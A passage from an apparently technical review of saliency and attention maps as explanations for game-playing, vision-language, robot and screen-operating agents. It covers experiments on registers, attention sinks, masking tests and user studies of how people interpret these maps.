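*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (first published in November 2025) also follows saliency maps through training, but it compares agents with each other rather than with people. The researchers label the objects in a fixed set of 50 images and add up the map's scores over each object's pixels. They then average over the images to get a profile, such as 60% for the bricks and 20% for the ball. Because the images stay the same, any change in the profile must come from changes in the network's weights.

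They trained agents with four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and made the maps mainly with relevance propagation. In Breakout, all the agents' profiles first moved away from the bricks and score and towards the ball and paddle, before the agents played noticeably better. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the values of actions, but stayed at about 20% in the actor-critic agents, trained with A2C and PPO.

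When the researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The DQN and QR-DQN agents therefore depended on how the bricks looked.

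Few people would have questioned a map that highlighted the bricks, since the aim of the game is to hit them. Ordinary scores didn't reveal a problem either, because the QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all reached about 400 points. Comparing the map with human gaze might have helped, since the human map that Guo and colleagues show for Breakout highlights the ball and paddle. But the mismatch would have suggested poor play, whereas the actual fault appeared only after the colours changed.

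A second experiment added an extra ball to a version of Pong. The ball earned no reward, but the map still highlighted it. When the researchers watched agents in a test where only one ball could be reached at a time, the agents sometimes went for the useless one, which confirmed that the highlight was a sign of odd behaviour.

The profiles include only labelled objects. If an agent relies on the clouds and nobody has labelled them, its profile will still look sensible. Adding a label for the rest of the picture would at least show how much of the map lies outside the labelled objects.

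### Why an unusual map need not be wrong

Gaze is an incomplete record of the information people use. Krauss and Yairi (2026) tried to measure what it misses in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*. They trained networks to predict the actions of the *Atari-HEAD* players, then removed different kinds of information and retrained. In one version, they replaced everything more than about 6 degrees from the player's gaze with an average image. A circle of that radius covers roughly 9% of the screen.

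Without the rest of the picture, the networks lost 35% to 44% of their advantage over always guessing the most common action. Removing the record of where the player was looking, but keeping the whole picture, reduced that advantage by only 2% to 3%. These are medians over 20 games, and the losses varied a lot from game to game.

Krauss and Yairi also grouped the frames by how well each network predicted the player's action. In the largest group, about a third of the frames, the area around the gaze was nearly enough to predict the action. In another group, 23% of the frames, accuracy fell from about 85% to below 40% without the surroundings. In frames like these, an agent whose map is bright far from the player's gaze may be using the same information as the player.

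This evidence is indirect because it concerns what a network needs to predict an action, which may differ from what the player used. For example, a network might infer from distant objects something the player remembered from a second earlier. Krauss and Yairi warn that such inferences would exaggerate the role of the surroundings.

People also look at things they turn out not to need. A player may look at a ghost just to check that it is too far away to be dangerous, but Guo and colleagues would treat that look as enough evidence that the ghost matters. If the agent ignores the ghost, its map will match where people look less closely, even though its decision may be just as good.

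An agent may also need less of the picture than a person does. *Attention Trajectories* describes a simulated arm that has to press one of four coloured buttons. When the buttons never moved, the agents relied more on the arm's joint angles and less on the image of the buttons. When the buttons shifted at random during training, their share of the saliency map rose. Ignoring the buttons is efficient while they stay in place, but it becomes a serious weakness if they move. Neither a saliency map nor a gaze recording shows whether they will.

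A map that resembles human gaze doesn't prove that an agent is sound either. Suppose a nearby ghost on the left changes one agent's raw score for moving left by −2 and another agent's by +2. The first agent tends to flee and the second tends to run into the ghost. Blurring the ghost gives a map score of ½ · 2² = 2 for both, so their maps are identical and both match the gaze of a player staring at the ghost. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle also had maps that looked right.

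The same problem arises if researchers choose a saliency method because its maps resemble gaze. A method that always highlighted moving objects would probably match gaze well in Atari games, even if it ignored the network.

### Training a model to produce human-like maps

*Saliency-R1* goes further and makes agreement with people part of the training. It describes a vision-language model, which receives an image and a question and writes out its reasoning before the answer. For each of 8,080 training questions, a box marks the part of the image needed for the answer. The map shows how much each image patch contributes directly to the words of the answer by way of the written reasoning. During training, the model receives

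reward = accuracy + format + share of the map's brightness inside the box.

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. The model generates eight responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

The share of brightness inside the box rose from 19.3% in the original model to 30.1%. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5 percentage points higher than with the same training without the map reward. More than half of that gain came from a single benchmark, in which the model has to find the odd one out among similar objects. When the researchers rewarded the map but not correct answers, accuracy was only 0.6 points below the full version, so the model evidently learned something useful from the boxes.

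But a map that improves because of a reward is weaker evidence about the model, because the reward can change the map without changing what the answer depends on. This map discards negative contributions. Suppose patches inside the box contribute a total of 1 to an answer's score and patches outside contribute a total of 3, so the box has 25% of the brightness. If two patches in the box gain contributions of +8 and −8, the score doesn't change, but the map includes only the +8, and the box's share rises to 9/12, or 75%. Nobody has shown that the trained model does this, but a higher share doesn't rule it out.

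The researchers therefore also ran a noise test. They added random noise to either the foreground or the background of the test images and measured accuracy, which was 70.8% for the original model and 74.4% for the trained one on clean images. The published table seems to have two columns in the wrong order, since as printed it has stronger noise doing less harm. With the columns swapped, the losses in percentage points are:

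| Noise added | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground, weaker | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Foreground, stronger | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Background, weaker | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Background, stronger | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Noise in the foreground hurt the trained model more, which suggests that its answers depend more on that part of the image. The share of brightness inside the box couldn't show this. Background noise hurt the trained model slightly more when the noise was weaker and equally when it was stronger, which doesn't support the claim in *Saliency-R1* that it hurt the trained model less. Both conclusions also hold if the columns are read in their printed order.

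The test doesn't show that the map reward caused the change, because the trained model also had other training that the original model didn't. Running the same test on the version trained without the map reward would separate the effect of the reward from that of the other training. Noisy images are also unlike the images the model normally receives, though both models were tested on the same ones.

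### Using gaze to choose what to test

Guo and colleagues recommend using differences between an agent's map and human gaze to find frames that are likely to yield testable hypotheses. This is a good use of the comparison because it saves effort without assuming that the human player looked in the right places. For example, if an agent's map is dark over the ball just before the agent misses, researchers can move the ball in that frame to find out whether the agent was using it.

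Researchers also need to check some frames where the maps agree with gaze, or they will miss faults like the Pong shortcut. They could test a random sample of these frames alongside the mismatched ones. If faults were equally common in both groups, comparing the maps with gaze would not help find them.

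## Attention maps in vision-language and robot agents

Many newer image-based agents use transformers, which are built around the attention mechanism, instead of the convolutional networks that played Atari games. A transformer computes attention weights whenever it runs, so an attention map needs no gradients or blurred copies of the image. Bright patches on bare walls and empty sky are common in these maps too, even though the maps look like a direct record of which parts of the image the agent used. Some of the causes are specific to attention.

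### Weights and values

A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer computes attention weights from the tokens' query and key vectors, multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, and adds up the results. An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors.

Suppose an agent receives three image patches, showing the sky, a car and the road, and uses a fourth token to produce the action. The query and key vectors have d = 4 dimensions, and the action token's query has dot products of 6, 2 and 0 with the keys for the sky, car and road. Dividing by √d = 2 gives 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the sky patch's attention weight is 20.1/23.8 = 0.84.

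| Patch | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.84 | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.017, 0.008) | 0.02 |
| Car | 0.11 | (3, −1) | (0.343, −0.114) | 0.36 |
| Road | 0.04 | (0.5, 1) | (0.021, 0.042) | 0.05 |

The output is the sum of the products, (0.381, −0.064). Nearly all of it comes from the car, but the attention map is bright over the sky and dim over the car.

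Weighting the attention by a gradient can correct this. *OGAM* (2026), a method for monitoring robots while they work, multiplies attention by its influence on the predicted action and sums the result over each object in the scene. If the action in the example depends only on the first number of the output, the action's derivative with respect to each attention weight is the first number of that patch's value vector. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 0.017 for the sky, 0.343 for the car and 0.021 for the road, so the car becomes the brightest patch.

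The sky still affects the output because the weights have to add up to 1 and the sky's weight is most of that total. If a researcher blocks the sky before the network computes the weights, the car's weight rises to 0.73 and the road's to 0.27. The output becomes (2.33, −0.46), about six times as large as before. If the researcher sets the sky's value vector to zero and leaves the weights alone, the output hardly changes. A researcher could call either procedure masking the sky, but only the first would suggest that the sky matters.

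### Background patches used as storage

A token takes in information from other tokens in every layer, so by the middle of the network, a token that began as a patch of sky may hold quite different information. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced many of the bright background patches in attention maps to this process.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" mainly studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Most of its patch tokens had a norm (the length of the token as a vector) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens occurred where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a uniform background. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

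To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict various facts from a single token:

| What the linear model predicted | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from a high-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
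| The object class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch but held far more information about the whole image, although the difference on ImageNet was small. Darcet and colleagues propose that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store other information.

An attention map that highlights a patch of sky could therefore be accurate, because the network does read that token. But the token may hold information about the type of aircraft in the middle of the picture rather than the sky pixels underneath it.

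To remove the high-norm patches, Darcet and colleagues trained the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The patches disappeared in all three kinds of model they tried, and the attention maps became smoother. They also tested a program that locates objects using the network's patch features. On one data set, adding registers raised its score from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but lowered it from 38.8 to 37.1 with another model, OpenCLIP.

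Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a small group of neurons in OpenCLIP creates the high-norm tokens that appear as bright spots. By copying the neurons' highest activation to a chosen patch and setting it to zero elsewhere, they could move the spots, and in one case arrange them in the shape of a heart, without retraining the model or changing the picture. The position of such a spot is therefore poor evidence about which part of the picture matters.

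They then moved the high activations to an extra token outside the image. The spots disappeared from the map, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they switched the neurons off without giving the activations another place, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The network's accuracy therefore depends on having somewhere to store these activations, but that place doesn't have to be in the sky.

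Later work complicates the comparison between registers and background patches. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates registers in DINOv2 more with high-level concepts, and high-norm patches more with structure and texture. Papers also define outlier tokens differently. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers. This makes models easier to compare, but every model has a top 2%, so having outliers by this definition isn't enough to show that a model uses patches as storage.

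### Attention sinks in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, a vision transformer passes its patch tokens to a language model, which also receives the text. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that some irrelevant patches were bright in the attention maps of one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, whichever word they examined. In one picture, the same patches were bright for both "knife" and "cup".

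Language models were already known to give large weights to tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation or the marker at the start of a text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In LLaVA's language model, the start marker has extremely large numbers at positions 1415 and 2533 of its token. Kang and colleagues found that the irrelevant patches had large numbers at the same two positions, and used this to identify them. For a token x with D numbers, they calculated

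φ(x) = max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / √(average of all the squared numbers in x),

and called a patch a visual sink if φ was at least 20. Tokens in this language model have 4,096 numbers, so a φ of 20 means that a single number supplies about a tenth of the sum of squares.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from receiving anything from the visual sinks. The model performed about as well as before, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches lowered its performance significantly. They also measured the length of each patch's contribution, as in the last column of the three-patch example, and found it much smaller for the sinks. The sinks were mostly in the background, so in this case a viewer who dismisses the bright background patches as irrelevant to the answer is largely right.

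The weight on the sinks does affect how the model performs. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute their own weights in parallel. When Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the sinks' weight to the other patches in every head, the model scored zero on all three benchmarks they reported for this test. They attribute the collapse to heads whose function is unrelated to the image. In the three-patch example, the same change would multiply the contributions of the car and the road by 4.2. An increase like this could give a strong effect to a head that had contributed very little, which may explain the collapse. Blocking the visual sinks may have been harmless because other sinks, such as the start marker, could still take up the weight.

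Moving the weight only in heads that already focused on other patches raised the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, from 31.1 to 33.7. This is some of the best support for attention maps as explanations, because changing the weights on relevant patches improved the answers. The result applies to selected heads with the sinks set aside, while many published maps average over all the heads.

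Researchers disagree about whether these sinks are related to the storage patches in the vision transformer. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the vision transformer's high-norm tokens and forms its own sinks, which are almost identical across images. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that the high-norm tokens pass into the language model and are crucial there. A bright background patch might therefore contain almost nothing about the image or a summary of all of it, and its brightness doesn't show which.

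### Agents with built-in attention

Some researchers added attention to game-playing agents specifically to make them easier to interpret. Mott and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent agent with attention on 57 Atari games. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) reports that this agent performed about as well as the best agents of the time.

Nikulin and colleagues made a smaller change to a standard convolutional agent. They added a module that computes a positive number for each position in the network's last grid of visual features and multiplies the features there by it. The map shows each number over the part of the screen that feeds that position. They trained five agents per game on six games. Adding the module did not lower the average score in Breakout, which was 624, compared with 618 for the standard agent. But the map was very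 coarse. A version with sharper maps scored 532 in Breakout and only 866 in BeamRider, where the standard agent scored 6,949.

An agent with built-in attention can still produce an unfaithful map, because later layers can offset the attention weights. Suppose a feature has the value 5, the attention module multiplies it by 0.2, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, so the feature contributes 3. If the attention module multiplied by 1 and the next layer by 0.6, the feature would still contribute 3, but its region would be five times brighter on the map.

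The researchers compared the maps with human gaze and wrote that all the models did better than random, but their results include exceptions. In Space Invaders, the sharper version scored −0.23 on a measure where an uninformative map scores about 0. They also interpreted single frames. In Seaquest, the map became brighter around the oxygen gauge as the supply ran low, and the submarine then surfaced. The gauge plausibly prompted the agent to surface, and editing the gauge without changing the actual oxygen supply would test this.

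In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) used a network that predicted steering from camera images and produced attention maps. They then masked the attended regions and discarded those that had no real effect on the prediction. This removes bright regions that don't matter, but it can't recover important regions that were dark on the original map, because it tests only the bright ones.

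### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to control a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", and produces movements. Developers often present attention maps as evidence that the model has learned the task. *WorldGuide* (2026), for example, shows maps that are bright on the objects and robot arms and dark on wall tiles and clutter, and says this demonstrates "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". The maps alone can't establish this immunity, but adding distractors and measuring the robot's success would test it directly.

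*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did more to connect attention with behaviour. The researchers studied two models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. For each step of the ten longest tasks, they averaged the attention from the action tokens to the image patches and compared it with the true positions of the robot and the relevant objects, which the simulator provides.

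In π0.5, 63% of the attention fell on the robot and the relevant objects, and the brightest patch was on them 63% of the time. For OpenVLA, the figures were 59% and 96%. π0.5's brightest patch was therefore somewhere else more than a third of the time, but the attention wasn't random. Shi and colleagues report an overlap between π0.5's brightest tenth of patches and the area covered by the robot and these objects that would be impossible if that area typically covered much more than 45% of the image, so evenly spread attention would have put less than 63% on it. The attention also moved as the task progressed, such as from the stove to the moka pot.

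The researchers then covered parts of the camera image with the background colour, black, or a coarse mosaic, and measured how often the robot completed its tasks. The table includes a third model, OpenVLA-OFT, and gives the fall in success rate in percentage points, averaged over four groups of tasks. With nothing covered, the three models succeeded in 86.6%, 69.5% and 96.2% of attempts.

| What the researchers covered | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
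|---|---|---|---|
| Target object, with background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Gripper, with background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper, with black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole robot, with background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Background, with black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Background, with a mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

These results support the maps at the level of whole objects. Attention was concentrated on the robot and the objects, and hiding them usually made the robot fail. The gripper results also suggest that π0.5 and OpenVLA use the sight of the gripper to determine its position. Both models coped well with a black shape in the gripper's place, which still shows where it is, but failed much more often when the gripper blended into the background.

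The background matters too, so some attention to it is probably justified. It is hard to say how much it matters, because the robot had presumably never worked in front of a completely black background, and the mosaic, which preserves the rough layout, did much less harm. The effect also varied between tasks. With a black background, π0.5's success in one task stayed at 56%, while in another it fell from 64% to zero. The background is also usually larger than the other regions, and Shi and colleagues didn't compare their masks with masks of equal size in other places. *See like a Robot* made that comparison.

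### Paths that the map leaves out

Shi and colleagues also blocked attention inside the models without changing the image. When they stopped OpenVLA's action tokens from attending to any image patch, the robot still completed 44% of the tasks that test spatial understanding, down from 75.5%. The robot was using its camera in those attempts, even though an attention map from actions to patches would have been completely dark, since it never succeeded when the researchers removed the image from the earlier stage, in which the model reads the image and the instruction together. The action tokens had evidently got visual information from the prompt tokens.

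In π0.5, blocking attention from the actions to the image reduced success almost to zero, so for this model the map covers a path that the robot needs. But the text tokens produced a surprise on the ten long tasks. Blocking attention to the instruction lowered success from 93.5% to 86.0%, while blocking attention to two tokens without any content, the start marker and a line break, lowered it to 57.5%. Shi and colleagues blocked the tokens before the network computed the weights, so the remaining weights had to grow, as they did when the sky was blocked. The result would make sense if these two tokens are sinks, though the experiment doesn't establish that. On the other three groups of tasks, neither change did any harm worth mentioning. (π0.5's normal success on the long tasks was 75.0% in the masking experiment, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

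A token can attract a lot of attention without being a sink. Other researchers had called the tokens for the first and last movements in the sequences that π0.5 plans sinks because they attract so much attention. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found that these tokens' value vectors were not negligible and that the attention depended on their position in the sequence.

A heat map over the current camera image may not explain how some robots choose their actions. The model in *EWAM* (2026) predicts features of future video frames and uses them to choose an action. *EWAM* treats the model's attention profiles only as observations and tests them by masking. Masking the current frame's features lowered the success rate from 92.8% to 81.4%, while masking the predicted future features lowered it to 3.55%. The current frame still matters because the predictions are based on it, but by the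 time the model chooses an action, most of the information it needs is in the predictions, which the heat map doesn't show.

Even an attention map that highlights the right object may be a poor guide to what the robot will do. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) measured the attention from an object's name in the instruction to the image after the object was moved. In π0.5, the share of this attention on the object's new position rose from 0% to 30%, which looks like good evidence that the model had located it. But locating an object is different from reaching for it, as the paper's title indicates. Shi and colleagues similarly found that robots often kept doing a familiar task after the researchers replaced an object's name in the instruction.

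There is little evidence about individual bright patches in robots' attention maps. Shi and colleagues masked regions supplied by the simulator, and *EWAM* masked whole sources of information. Neither masked the patches that were bright on the map, as Kim and Canny did, so a developer who finds a bright patch on a kitchen wall can't tell from these results whether the robot needs it.

### Agents that operate a screen

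A screen agent receives a screenshot and an instruction and decides where to click. Researchers usually make its attention map from the attention weights between the words it generates and the image patches. *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows such a map for the instruction "pin Jack's conversation", with high attention in the upper right of the screen, where the agent should look. A few well-chosen examples like this are only weak evidence that attention generally falls in the right place.

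In one design, the map has a much stronger connection to the action. GUI-Actor, the agent on which *V2P* (2025) builds, chooses where to click using a distribution of attention over the patches, instead of writing out coordinates. A bright patch on this map is a place the agent is likely to click, because the map is part of the agent's output. Explaining why the agent favors that place would require a second map, showing which parts of the screenshot determined the first.

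*Agent-ScanKit* (2025) describes a counterfactual test of screen agents. The researchers covered the button or icon that the agent was supposed to click, then compared the agent's attention and click with those for the original screenshot. Some agents still attended to the covered area and gave the same coordinates. Others attended elsewhere and chose another way to proceed, such as using the search box. The researchers attribute the first pattern to memory, meaning that the agent had learned where the button usually is.

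If that is right, a person would see a bright patch over an area with nothing useful in it, and the map would still be accurate about the agent. The cover could also have attracted attention because it is a conspicuous new object. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which they edited the target instead of covering it, and some agents again behaved as if nothing had changed. One agent, GUI-Owl, tapped the covered target but looked for alternatives when the target had been edited. The published maps are individual examples, so they don't establish how often attention and clicks change together. Repeating the comparison on several hundred screenshots, with a cover of the same size elsewhere on the screen as a control, would measure this.

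## What people learn about agents from saliency maps

Most people who look at a saliency map can't check it by covering a button, editing the game or scrambling the network. They have only the map and what they already know about the task. The student survey of Breakout agents and the chess study suggested that a map can help such people, but that the wrong kind of map can leave them worse off than having none. In other studies, non-experts had to predict an agent's next move, describe its strategy or pick the better of two agents. On the whole, the maps helped less than the researchers expected.

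### Predicting the next move

Object maps show how much an agent's Q-value falls when a program paints over one object. Before asking people to make predictions with these maps, Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could match them to gameplay. Their 40 participants watched five-second clips of Ms. Pac-Man, then looked at three map frames for each clip. In half the trials, the frames came from a different clip in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently. Participants correctly judged whether the maps and clip belonged together 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

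When the researchers pooled the answers, the share of participants who answered "match" separated the two kinds of trial fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. But pooling 40 people's answers cancels out individual mistakes, and someone looking at a map alone doesn't have that benefit.

In the prediction task, people who saw maps and people who saw screenshots did about equally well overall, but the groups differed more on individual clips. In one clip, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards ordinary pellets. Most of the screenshots group (75%) expected a left turn, but 60% of the maps group correctly predicted that Pac-Man would continue down, and they pointed to the pellets below, which were dark on the map. The maps group did significantly better on two of the ten clips and significantly worse on one. None of these three results would remain significant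 after correcting for ten comparisons, although a test of whether the maps' effect varied between clips gave p = 0.005.

The two groups also had different information because the maps replaced the screenshots. The maps left out the walls and made it hard to tell what the objects were, so equal scores may be a better result for the maps than they seem. But the program uses the agent's chosen action to make an object map, so the map of the last frame may have contained a hint about the answer, as in the chess puzzles.

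Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, avoided this problem by asking for predictions before showing explanations. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI, and built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to choose one quarter of the map to attack at each turn. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. To explain the choice, one group was also shown saliency maps, another reward bars, and a third both, while a control group saw neither. An explanation could improve predictions only if people learned something from it that applied to later decisions.

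The reward bars depend on how the agent learns. Instead of a single Q-value for each action, this agent learns one for each of six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a), where c runs over the kinds of reward.

Each bar shows one of these components. The researchers also made five saliency maps for each component by changing properties of the objects and measuring how much the component changed. For example, they turned a friend into an enemy or altered an object's health by 30%.

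Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group appeared to improve over time. At four of the decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. When the agent acted counter-intuitively, such as by attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group scored 25% or less, which is no better than guessing. At three other points, the control group did best and the people who saw both explanations did worst.

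Too much information may be the reason. At every decision point, having both explanations slowed people down by more than the sum of the separate delays from maps and bars. People in this group had at least 8 minutes per decision but ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Describing how the agent plays

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made its choices. They graded the descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, with each idea worth 25%.

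| Comparison | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|
| Maps and bars, compared with neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars, compared with everyone who didn't | 0.0123 |
| Everyone who saw maps, compared with everyone who didn't | 0.0858 |

The last row measures the average effect of adding maps, with or without bars. About half of the people who saw maps also saw bars, so the row doesn't test maps alone. Anderson and colleagues don't give a p-value for maps alone against the control group, but they conclude that people needed both explanations to do significantly better than the control group.

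Maps and bars also seemed to reveal different things. Eight participants noticed that the agent wrongly predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to do this in training, when it sometimes attacked its own side at random. All eight had seen the reward bars. If half of the participants saw bars, this would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. A map could show which objects the prediction depended on, but not that the agent was predicting a loss.

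Of the fifteen participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, ten had seen saliency maps. A result at least this favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers selected both observations from 18 themes because they looked interesting, so the evidence for either is weaker than these figures suggest.

Huber and colleagues studied a different kind of help, short videos of an agent's play, in the paper that also tested relevance propagation on Pac-Man agents. They trained one agent with the normal rewards, one with rewards only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Some videos of each agent showed five randomly chosen moments. Others left out near-duplicates and showed moments when the best Q-value was much higher than the second-best, so a wrong move would matter. Half of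 the participants saw the videos with saliency maps overlaid in green.

The 133 participants, recruited online, first selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. Then, for each pair of agents, they chose the one they would want to play on their behalf and received a small bonus if they chose the higher-scoring agent.

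| Moments in the video | Saliency maps | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.5 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

In the videos without maps, selecting the moments improved the scores for objects (p = 0.008) and for choosing the better agent (p = 0.014). In the videos with maps, it significantly improved the object score (p = 0.00003) but not the score for choosing the better agent (p = 0.18). The maps made no significant difference to either score.

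One result may be worse for the maps than the paper suggests. When maps were added to random moments, the score in the object task fell by half. The researchers report p = 0.965 for this comparison, but they appear to have used one-sided tests, which checked only whether maps improved the scores. A test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.035. Nobody had predicted harm, and one such result among many tests could be chance, but a future study should check it.

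Two other results are weak evidence of a benefit. The maps helped people choose the better agent when the moments were random (p = 0.062), and they raised the scores of written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 points when the moments were selected (p = 0.088). Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values.

The descriptions improved mainly because participants wrote that the agent focused on the area around Pac-Man. The researchers counted this as correct for all three agents because they regarded Pac-Man's position as the agents' main source of information. Yet they acknowledge that nobody can yet obtain the ground truth about an agent's reasoning. If the maps showed this focus incorrectly, participants could have earned the point by repeating the error.

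### Why the maps may have helped so little

Most of Huber and colleagues' participants explained their answers by describing how the agents played. In the groups with maps, fewer than a third of the explanations in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. One participant wrote, "The green highlights didn't seem to help much", while others found the green hard to see or thought reading it took practice.

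The videos made the saliency maps harder to interpret. They ran at 30 frames a second, but the agent made a new decision only every fourth frame. To reduce flicker, the researchers blended the maps between decisions, so three of every four frames showed a mixture. They also rescaled the maps for each decision to run from 0 to 1, which hid how large an effect the highlighted region had.

The maps may also have lacked the right information. Huber and colleagues had found in a randomisation test that these maps barely distinguished one action from another. A viewer who wondered why Pac-Man went left rather than right would have seen much the same map in either case.

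People with some training in AI may benefit more from the maps. When choosing the better agent, those who had taken a course or done research in AI averaged 2.25 and 2.5 correct answers out of 3 in the two groups with maps, compared with 1.6 in the group that saw selected moments without maps. But each average comes from only four or five people.

### The tasks that suit a map

There is much more evidence about image classifiers. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance on tasks. The review excluded studies that used video or measured only people's understanding of a system, so it has little direct evidence about agents apart from the chess study.

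Of the 47 studies that compared showing people maps with showing them no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

How much the maps helped depended strongly on the task. They helped most consistently when people were checking whether a classifier relied on something it shouldn't, such as a background feature. They didn't help people understand why a classifier confused two similar species of fox, because the maps looked almost the same for both. There was no convincing evidence that maps helped people classify images themselves, even when those people were doctors reading medical scans.

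According to Müller, this is because a map can show where the important region is but not what the network does with it. A map therefore helps when a person needs to know the location, such as when looking for an unwanted cue in a corner of the image. It is usually less useful for predicting an agent's next move, because the viewer can often see the important objects already and needs to know how the agent responds to them.

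Saliency maps also did worse than extended maps or other types of explanation in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them. The researchers' interests may partly explain that gap, since they ran the user study to evaluate a new technique in about half of the publications in the review. Still, adding information about what the network had recognised in the bright region made the maps more helpful in every study that tried it.

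### How people misread a bright region

Anderson and colleagues told their participants that saliency maps are "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". They wanted viewers to infer the agent's intentions from its "gaze". The comparison is easy to understand but misleading. Unlike a human player, the agent didn't have to look anywhere, because it received the whole game map at once, as seven layers of 40 × 40 pixels. If a tank was bright on one of the health maps, changing its health would have changed one of the six predicted rewards.

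Comparing saliency maps to human gaze also encourages people to judge an agent's skill by its map. In Huber and colleagues' pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over many areas, because it seemed to be considering more information. According to the researchers, the agent's attention was spread out because it hadn't yet learned what was important. A narrow highlight isn't a sign of skill either, since an agent that copies its moves from a few hint pixels can produce one.

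People also add reasons that the map doesn't show. One participant in the strategy game wrote, "I think it considers own HP [health points] first then Friend/Enemy status", and predicted the wrong target. The maps came from separate changes to the same input, so they could show which changes had larger effects but not the order in which the agent considered anything. Someone in the control group correctly predicted the same decision by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

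People who know a game can easily invent reasons for an agent's behaviour. Those who expected Pac-Man to go for the cherry had a sensible reason, but the agent didn't go for it. Iyer and colleagues warn that it is tempting to describe the agent as seeking food and avoiding ghosts, when it has only learned to maximise its reward. Specialists also invent reasons, as the untested claims about Atari agents show.

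The most dangerous mistake is to trust an agent because its map looks right. Müller's review reports that people who saw a map highlighting informative areas tended to assume the system was correct. In several studies, maps made people agree with a system more often without making their own answers more accurate. One study found that maps made people agree more with a system's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. In another, doctors who saw maps on normal scans were more likely to diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

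In several studies in the review, researchers deliberately distorted the maps or made them highlight irrelevant areas, and this had little effect on how well people did. One explanation is that people weren't using the maps much, in which case good maps wouldn't have changed their minds either.

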